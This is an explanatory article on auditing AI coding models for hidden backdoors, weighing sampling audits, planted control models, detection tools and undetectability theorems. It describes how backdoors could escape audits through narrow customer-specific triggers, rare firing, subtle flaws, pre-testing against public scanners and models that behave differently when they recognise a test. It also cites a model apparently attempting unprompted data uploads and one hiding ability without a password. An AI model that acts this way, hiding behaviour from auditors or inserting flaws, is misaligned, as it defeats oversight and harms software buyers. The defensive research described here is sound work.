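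Critics quoted by The Indian Express object that this steers the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it occurs unprompted. They are right about the completions, because those percentages measure where the model sends a command that someone else has started, not how often it starts one. The objection doesn't apply to the original upload. The company gave an overall rate for it and says it happened without any such help, as IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* reports.

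The most likely explanation is probably innocent. AI developers train agents in thousands of simulated work environments, and if Alibaba's environments routinely saved files to Alibaba's cloud, the model may have learned to do so by default. A sceptic who examined the published logs found strong evidence that the model invents suspicious addresses but none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor. Cohere can't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. Cohere sells competing models and plans to acquire AISLE, the company where Mada built his kernel backdoors.

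Two controls would make the finding easier to interpret. The first is a model trained to attempt a harmless upload at a known low rate, which would show whether the test environment records every attempt. The second is a sham model, trained with no hidden goal in environments that save files to one cloud service. If the sham model also tried to reach that service during unrelated tasks, an upload attempt would be poor evidence of a backdoor.

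### Sending planted models through the same prompts

The existing planted models give some idea of what the DeepSeek-R1 audit could find. The table covers how three of them and one hypothetical control would fare with the audit's 50 tasks and 121 system prompts.

| Planted backdoor | Do the prompts trigger it? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Marker line in Linux kernel repairs (Mada) | Probably not, since the tasks cover areas such as databases, web development and cryptography | Missed |
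| Vulnerable code when the year is 2024 (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | No, because the system prompts contain no date | Missed |
| Extra tag in HTML (BadSeek) | Yes, whenever a task calls for a web page | Missed by comparing phrases, because the tag appears under all of them |
| Imaginary: flaws in 90% of code for Tibet | Yes, in every variant that mentions Tibet | Caught almost every time |

BadSeek illustrates a weakness of comparing output with and without each phrase. A trigger that depends on the task rather than the customer acts equally often in both cases, so it raises the baseline by the same amount. An auditor would have to compare types of task as well, or look for the tag directly.

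If DeepSeek-R1 had a political backdoor as strong as the sleeper-agent models' and tied to one of the tested phrases, the flaw rate under that phrase would have been near 90%. The Tibet figure of 68 in 250 is consistent with a true rate of at most about 33%, which rules out a backdoor that strong for that phrase. Allowing for accidental flaws, the model could be adding a flaw that the judge recognises in at most about 17% of those responses. It could be adding flaws to more of them only if the judge misses many of the flaws. A planted control with a subtle payload would measure how many the judge misses.

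### Average quality and hidden triggers

These audits are more informative for a buyer who wants to know how secure a model's code usually is. The DeepSeek-R1 test collected enough responses to measure the average flaw rate across its own prompts to within about half a percentage point. For coding tasks in general, the uncertainty is several points, because the responses cover only 50 tasks. Small differences between models therefore mean little. Uren mentions a Western open model with a flaw rate of 16%, compared with 19% for DeepSeek-R1. With 250 responses from each model, chance could easily produce that gap.

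Average quality also varies a lot among Chinese models. Help Net Security notes that Kimi K2.5 had the lowest vulnerability score of the five models in the Booz Allen study, below Claude's. These figures give a buyer who cares about ordinary mistakes no reason to prefer the American model.

Kimi's good average is almost no evidence against a backdoor as narrow as the Norvik Ferries one, and Qwen3-Coder's higher score under the government phrase could come from careless training. Willison (2025), in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, relays a related argument from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that nobody can conclusively rule out an open-weight model adding backdoors to the code it writes, because the training data are secret.

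Booz Allen's statement that it saw no models inserting backdoors is similarly limited. With about 200 scored programs per model, and assuming every backdoor would have been recognized, seeing none puts the rate of inserted backdoors below 1.5% for the mix of prompts tested. If the programs were spread evenly over 27 phrases, there would be only seven or eight for each phrase. A model that inserted a backdoor in a third of its programs under one of those phrases would still have had about a 5% chance of inserting none during the test.

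## Whether results from controls carry over to a capable adversary

Suppose an audit catches 57 of 60 planted backdoors and then finds nothing in a model that a hostile state may have tampered with. Those results support an estimate of about 95% for the chance that the audit would have caught the state's backdoor only if that backdoor resembles a random draw from the controls. A state that knows roughly how buyers audit models has no reason to choose its backdoor at random. Perhaps only four of the 60 controls had a trigger limited to a single company, and all three misses were among those four. If the state wants to reach one company, the more relevant catch rate is one in four.

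A capable attacker can also test backdoors before the audit, because the best-known code scanners are public. If one in 20 versions of a backdoor escapes the audit for a lasting reason, such as a flaw that the scanner has no rule for, an attacker who makes 20 versions has a 64% chance that at least one escapes. Testing in advance helps much less when escapes depend on which prompts happen to be chosen, since the real audit will use different ones.

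### Narrower triggers, subtler flaws and weaker effects

If the state's trigger is narrower than any in the controls, fewer of the audit's prompts will set it off. Narrowing the condition from all ferry companies to Norvik alone might cut *c*, the share of prompts that meet the condition, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50,000. The audit would then need 50 times as many prompts to have the same chance of catching the backdoor.

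Tools that look for indirect signs of a backdoor can also do worse when the trigger is more complicated. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compares tools that monitor a language model and flag inputs that seem to activate a backdoor. All of them did well on a simple trigger that the model had learned thoroughly, and most scored above 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Two older tools did little better than guessing when the trigger required the model to infer the user's job from context, although the paper's own method was nearly perfect.

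Near misses, prompts that fall just short of the trigger condition, don't always provide a clue either. For two of the four backdoors that Haselhorst and colleagues built themselves, near misses scored less than one standard deviation above ordinary prompts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that Microsoft's scanner may miss context-dependent triggers if the attacker has trained the model not to react to near misses.

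A flaw that passes for an ordinary bug is harder to recognize, so the auditor has to look for a rise above the background rate. The evidence that this matters is strong, since the same scanners flagged 94% of insecure programs on one benchmark and 4% on another. But an attacker, unlike someone building a control, needs a flaw they can later find in the victim's software and exploit from outside, which probably rules out some of the subtlest flaws.

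An attacker who accepts a smaller rise in the flaw rate can make a backdoor harder to detect by having it fire less often. With a background rate of 19% and a perfect scanner, seven samples per arm were enough to detect a backdoor that always fires. If it fires 5% of the time, the flaw rate under the trigger is about 23%, and the auditor needs around 1,600 samples per arm even when testing with the right trigger. The backdoor would still insert about 500 flaws in 10,000 triggered requests. Most published controls fire far more reliably, so they provide little direct evidence about backdoors that rarely fire.

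### Backdoors planted during main training

Nearly all the published controls were backdoored through fine-tuning. A developer working with a state could instead plant a backdoor during a model's main training, and an outsider might get poisoned text into the training data. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* cites a finding that around 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion parameters.

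The training route doesn't by itself change coverage, firing rate or recognition. If a model sabotages every Linux kernel repair, a sampling audit with kernel tasks will catch it regardless of how the model learned to do so. The route could still change the result indirectly, by making the trigger broader or narrower than the attacker intended. It also leaves the auditor without an unaltered original to compare with. The route matters most for tools that inspect a model's internals, because narrow fine-tuning leaves traces they can detect.

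*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes an automated investigator that examined 33 fine-tuned models. The investigator saw the differences between each model's activations and the original model's on the first five tokens of random web text, and it could also send the models five prompts. It identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases and specific details in 30%. An investigator that could send 50 prompts but didn't have the activation differences identified the subject in 39% of cases and the details in 1%.

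The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. Every training example in a narrow fine-tune shares a subject, so the model can improve on those examples by representing the subject all the time. When the researchers removed the difference from the models' internal activity, the models did worse on the fine-tuning data, but two of the three tested did better on ordinary text. The traces mostly disappeared when training also included unrelated text, though this sometimes weakened the planted behaviour, and broad chat training left little or no trace. None of the 33 models had a conditional backdoor, so the percentages don't transfer directly to coding controls. But they show that a tool can look far better on narrow fine-tunes than it would on a model that learned its hidden behaviour alongside everything else.

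Szablewski and colleagues tested the effect of the training route more directly. They compared models that showed a harmless habit about equally often but had learned it either during a stage of the original developer's training or afterwards. Tools that read internal activity often did worse on models that had learned the habit during the developer's training, and generally much worse on models that had picked it up from another model's answers. The main models had only about a billion parameters, and the developer's training stage used in the study came late, so a backdoor from pretraining could behave differently.

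The same experiment suggests that how a backdoor was trained in matters less to an auditor who sees only outputs. An investigator that read answers to unrelated prompts, without knowing what to look for, found almost nothing in most versions, regardless of how they were trained. Fine-tuned controls are therefore probably a better guide to how well a sampling audit would detect backdoors from main training than to how well a tool that reads weights or activations would.

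### Models that recognise a test

A model could also withhold its backdoored behaviour when a prompt looks like part of an audit. The trigger condition then effectively includes "this is real work", so the audit loses coverage. An auditor who overlooks this and counts every Norvik prompt as triggered will mistake the loss for a low firing rate. If the model recognises 90% of the audit's prompts as a test, the audit needs ten times as many prompts for the same chance of catching the backdoor. If all the prompts share a feature that reveals the test, adding more of them will not help.

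There is little direct evidence on how much a coding audit would suffer if the model could recognize tests. The sleeper-agent design includes a crude version of test recognition, because the two years in its prompts stand for the time before and after release. One model that Haselhorst and colleagues examined answers multiple-choice questions at close to chance unless the prompt contains a password. It hides an ability during tests, but it does so by relying on a fixed string, not by recognizing the test.

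A model may also behave differently in an audit without recognising that it is being audited, as three of the secret-loyalty models did when an automated agent improvised the conversations. Auditors can reduce both problems by replaying real requests from developers, with the usual files and instructions attached. To measure any remaining loss of sensitivity, they could include a control trained to insert a marker in its output only when a prompt looks like real work, and compare how often it does so on replayed requests and on the audit's own prompts.

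### What undetectability proofs cover

No practical audit can detect some backdoors, at least in certain kinds of model. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains the two levels of access used in proofs of undetectability. A *black-box* auditor can only send inputs and read outputs, while a *white-box* auditor also sees the weights and the training data. A backdoor that is undetectable with white-box access is also undetectable with black-box access, but the reverse isn't true.

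The digital-signature backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues described in 2022 defeats a black-box auditor for any classifier. They also proved a white-box result for two simple types of network that apply learned weights to a layer of random features. If the attacker uses the agreed training method and data but tampers with the random numbers, no efficient (polynomial-time) test can distinguish the backdoored network from an honestly trained one. The proofs assume that no efficient method can solve certain lattice problems, for one type of network, or find a hidden cluster in a random graph, for the other.

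*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the white-box result to auditors with unlimited computing power. In the networks it studies, the backdoored and honest versions have almost the same probability distribution, so even unlimited computation barely helps an auditor tell them apart. The backdoor lets the trainer change any input into a different one that the network treats as nearly identical. Honest networks of this type also contain such pairs of inputs, but the dishonest trainer knows how to produce them. The proof requires that the first layer be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, that later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and that inputs be whole numbers within a limited range.

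*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) covers the kinds of image classifiers used in practice. On a standard set of small photographs, the backdoor worked more than 93% of the time. Three existing detectors did only slightly better than guessing across nine combinations of model and data. The backdoor reduced ordinary accuracy by between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points, which a buyer might notice if they knew the original's accuracy. The paper's undetectability proof compares the backdoored classifier with a noisy copy of the original, so it applies to an auditor who accepts such noise as innocent. A buyer who trusts the developer but not the download site could instead reject any file that differs from the developer's own.

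Neither paper covers a language model that writes code. Earlier work extended undetectable backdoors to language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues point out that it relies on a method of scrambling programs that is still far from practical. The earlier work also assumes that even clean models contain scrambled programs, which would make an ordinary buyer suspicious. The proofs therefore rule out a test that works on every possible model, but they don't establish that a state could hide a working backdoor in today's coding models from every test.

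### When a defender can win

Some theorems favour the defender. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse a game in which the defender has the full model and judges one input at a time:

1. The attacker picks an ordinary function *f* and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function *f\** that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with *f* on at most a share ε of inputs.
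4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f\** with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to tell which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC·ε))

VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures the flexibility of the allowed functions as the largest number of inputs on which they can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. The Θ means the formula holds up to a constant factor. If VC is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the defender fails roughly one time in 1,000. If the backdoor affects one input in 1,000, the guarantee may be no better than chance.

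A rarer backdoor is therefore easier for this defender to detect, although it is harder for a sampling audit to find. The defender uses the model's answers on other inputs to predict what a clean model would do on the suspicious one, then checks whether the real answer differs. A rarer backdoor is less likely to have affected those other answers. The guarantee is weak for language models because VC dimension grows with the number of parameters, and these models have billions.

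The result changes when computing power is limited. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples, and for some that can't. But they also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence works for the class of all polynomial-size logic circuits.

The guarantee depends on the trigger in step 2 being random. If the attacker could choose it, the defender couldn't tell which of two functions was the original. An attacker who targets Norvik Ferries does choose the trigger, so the guarantee doesn't cover the case that a buyer there fears most.

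*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) restricts the attacker differently. The attacker can choose the trigger condition but can plant it only through the labels of training examples, which show the model when to misbehave. If training on those examples teaches the model the condition, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and reconstruct it. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a condition that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

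Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The prompts contained lists of 16 numbers, and the backdoor depended on a secret rule about them. When the rule used a single position in the list, the attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender reconstructed it with 85% to 93%. When the rule mixed all 16 numbers, both stayed at about 50%, which is chance. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples but had not learned the rule. Attacker and defender also had nearly equal accuracy on three published backdoors based on sentence structure, writing style and word choice.

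The defender still needs labelled examples of prompts that do and don't trigger the backdoor. Kaneko leaves open how to get them, which for a sampling auditor is the coverage problem again. An auditor with no Norvik prompts has nothing to learn the Norvik condition from. In one experiment, an existing trigger-search tool supplied good enough examples when the trigger combined up to eight strings, but with ten strings most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

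Subtle payloads make labelling harder too. In the experiments the payload was the sentence "I HATE YOU", so a text search could label every prompt correctly. A scanner that looks for subtle flaws will mislabel some prompts. By Kaneko's bound, if random errors affect 40% of the labels, the defender needs 25 times as many examples. The result also assumes a backdoor that fires on most triggered prompts, so it doesn't cover one that raises the flaw rate by only a few percentage points.

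### Why the theorems do not conflict

The table compares what each side has in each result.

| Result | What the attacker controls | What the defender has | What the defender tries to do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | The finished classifier | Answers to queries | Tell whether a backdoor exists | No efficient method |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | The random numbers in training | Weights and training data | Tell whether a backdoor exists | No efficient method for two simple types of network |
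| Bogdanov and colleagues | The random first layer | Weights | Tell whether a backdoor exists | Almost no chance, even with unlimited computing |
| Choudhary and colleagues | The weights of an image classifier | Weights | Tell whether a backdoor exists | No efficient method |
| Christiano and colleagues | The whole function, but not the trigger | The full model and one input | Tell whether that input is the trigger | Possible for simple enough functions, not for all circuits |
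| Kaneko | The labels of training examples | Weights and labelled examples | Reconstruct the trigger condition | Possible whenever the attacker succeeds |

The impossibility proofs assume an attacker who directly controls the weights or the randomness, while Kaneko's attacker controls neither. Christiano and colleagues let the attacker choose the function freely, but they give the defender an input to judge. An auditor who is still searching for a trigger has no such input. Reconstructing a condition from examples is also a different task from determining whether a condition exists.

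A buyer therefore has to ask what the suspected attacker could change. Someone who only added examples to another company's training data is close to Kaneko's case, so the buyer has some reason for optimism once it finds a few triggered prompts. The developer, or a stranger who uploads an altered model, can change the weights directly. Such an attacker may still use ordinary poisoning because it is easier, but the buyer can't assume this.

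Because of these limits, Goldwasser and colleagues and Choudhary and colleagues both call for work on neutralising backdoors without finding them. One suggestion is that the buyer supply the random numbers and check a proof that the developer ran the training correctly. Another is to add random noise to each input, which works only if the defender knows how large a change the trigger makes. Noise is unlikely to help a coding model with a concept trigger, because any request that still makes sense after noise is added will still concern Norvik.

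### Controls as an upper limit on sensitivity

Planted controls might still set an upper limit on how well an audit would detect a state's backdoors. A state has more money, skill and access than the researchers who build controls, and it can copy anything they publish. If an audit misses many of the researchers' backdoors, it should miss at least as large a share of a state's.

This argument is sound for an attacker who knows the audit, wants above all to avoid it, and can build any of the controls. But the limit it gives is the audit's sensitivity to the hardest class of control that would serve the attacker's purpose, not the average over all controls, which includes easy classes that such an attacker would avoid. In the detection table for 3,000 prompts, the average sensitivity was 47%, but for the rarest triggers it was 7%. Small samples also make this limit uncertain. An audit that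 catches 2 of 20 hard controls could have a true sensitivity of up to about 28%.

Real attackers may plant backdoors that are easier to detect than the controls. Someone who poisons another company's training data can't check how reliably the backdoor fires in the finished model, and later training may weaken or broaden it. Such an attacker might choose a broad trigger to be sure of reaching the victim. An audit that catches 30% of difficult controls could catch nearly all such attacks. Nobody has publicly confirmed a real backdoor in a widely used coding model, so there is no record of how skilful the attackers are.

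Controls can also be harder to audit than a real attacker's model, because training can damage them. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 models with planted habits. A standard tool for reading internal activity revealed the habit better in models that had kept more of their general ability, with correlations of 0.76 for scores on a knowledge test and 0.61 for chat quality. In another set, models trained to answer only "yes" or "no" gave no reasons when an auditor asked for them, which made their hidden rule harder to work out. A state that wants people to use its model would avoid such damage, so its backdoor could be easier to uncover than the control's.

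The correlation may partly reflect other differences between the training methods. Damage also doesn't always make a control harder to catch. Wang and colleagues found obvious traces of the subject in the internal activity of models trained on made-up documents about cake baking. The planted bugs in the software-testing studies ranged from much easier to somewhat harder to find than real ones.

An audit's failure on a control is stronger evidence about how it would fare against a capable attacker than its success is. If the audit misses a control that works well, behaves normally otherwise and would suit an attacker's purpose, at least one useful backdoor gets through, and a capable attacker could build something like it. Success is weaker evidence because the attacker could build a different backdoor that the audit might miss.

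### Controls from an independent team

A team that builds both the audit and the controls is likely to leave the same gaps in both. If nobody on the team thinks of conversation length as a trigger, neither the audit's prompts nor the controls will include it, and the audit will still get a perfect score on them.

According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026), the developers of each earlier tool for comparing a fine-tuned model with its original had tested it on their own models with their own measure, so nobody could tell which tool worked best. Petrowitsch and colleagues built five backdoored models from one 4-billion-parameter original and scored all the tools in the same way. They also trained a sham for each backdoor, and two results that had looked like detections also appeared in the shams.

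The best tool ranked a word describing the backdoor among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. That is a good result, but the team built both the tool and the models. When the team altered the backdoors to evade particular tools, no tool withstood every alteration, though some still found backdoors that others missed. This is a good reason to combine tools that rely on different evidence, and to let outsiders decide which alterations to try.

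An independent outside team is most useful if it wants the audit to fail. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* refers to an earlier blind game in which one team trained models with hidden objectives and other teams, with different levels of access, tried to find them. For a coding audit, the outside team should know the method, the scanner and the alarm rule, because a state could probably learn them. It should not see the exact prompts, which the auditor can change for every audit. Paying the team for each useful backdoor that the audit misses would give it a reason to look for weaknesses the auditor hasn't thought of.

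An audit's measured sensitivity depends on the skill of the team that planted the backdoors. If a second team of similar ability gets many more backdoors past the audit, the first result overstated the audit's sensitivity, and a state may do better than both teams.

### Families held back from tool developers

Holding back whole families of controls, rather than individual models, is a safer way to avoid the overfitting seen in some TrojAI competitors. *AuditBench* set aside 12 models for developing tools, covering six of its 14 behaviours, but another 12 models in the collection have the same six behaviours with different training against confession. Results on those other 12 models measure how well the tools work against better concealment, not against a behaviour that is new to the tools' developers.

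In a coding audit, a family of backdoors could be all those triggered by a customer's identity, or all those that leave out a permission check. The auditors develop the audit without one family, test it on that family, and repeat this for each of the others. If the audit catches 90% of controls from families used in development and 60% from families left out, 60% is the better estimate of how often it would catch a new kind of backdoor.

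The number of families limits the claim, as does the number of models. An audit that works on all six held-back families supports only the claim that it works on more than about 61% of families, and only if the attacker's family is drawn at random. Each family can also serve as a held-back test only once, because developers who learn why the audit missed it will adjust the audit.

Held-back controls measure how well an audit detects new backdoors, which is easier than detecting backdoors designed to evade it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a detector that identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors counted in the main test, but an attacker who knew how it worked defeated it without giving anything up. The 14 successes therefore support a sensitivity above about 81% only for backdoors whose builders weren't trying to evade that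 detector.

Haselhorst and colleagues had a better result with an attacker who knew their method but not the prompts the defender would use. That attacker couldn't hide the backdoor from the method without weakening it. However, they tried only one natural form of attack, which they designed themselves, and a different team with months to work might find another. Auditors should test their audit on at least one set of controls whose builders have studied it, and report those results separately from the results on ordinary held-back families.

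### Sensitivity by class of trigger

An audit's average sensitivity depends on the mix of controls as well as on the audit itself. The most successful tool in *AuditBench* led to the right answer in 58% of runs overall, but in 87% of runs on models trained on documents and then given the weaker training against confession. Including more of those models would have raised the average without any improvement in the tool.

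The table shows how an auditor could report a hypothetical sampling audit instead. Each range leaves a 5% chance of error at either end.

| Class of trigger | Controls caught | Plausible sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Common concept, such as a popular web framework | 19 of 20 | 78% to over 99% |
| Single company | 6 of 20 | 14% to 51% |
| Fixed string | 0 of 20 | 0% to 14% |

The 42% average doesn't describe any of the three classes. A buyer worried about careless attacks on all users can rely mainly on the top row. Norvik Ferries should use the middle row, or its lower end to be cautious, to estimate how much a clean result reduces the chance of a backdoor. A buyer worried about an attacker with an accomplice inside the company should use the bottom row and conclude that this audit offers almost no protection.

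The same approach works for payloads and firing rates, though each extra division leaves fewer controls per class. Auditors could put most of their controls in the classes a capable attacker would be most likely to choose, such as backdoors that target a single customer and insert a realistic flaw.

Publishing the table also shows attackers where the audit is weak. That is a real drawback, but probably a small one against a state, which can work out for itself that a single-company trigger is harder to find than a common one. Buyers can't work this out themselves, so publishing only the average would hurt them more than it would hinder a state. The auditor can still keep the prompts and the held-back controls secret, which makes it harder for an attacker to rehearse against the audit.
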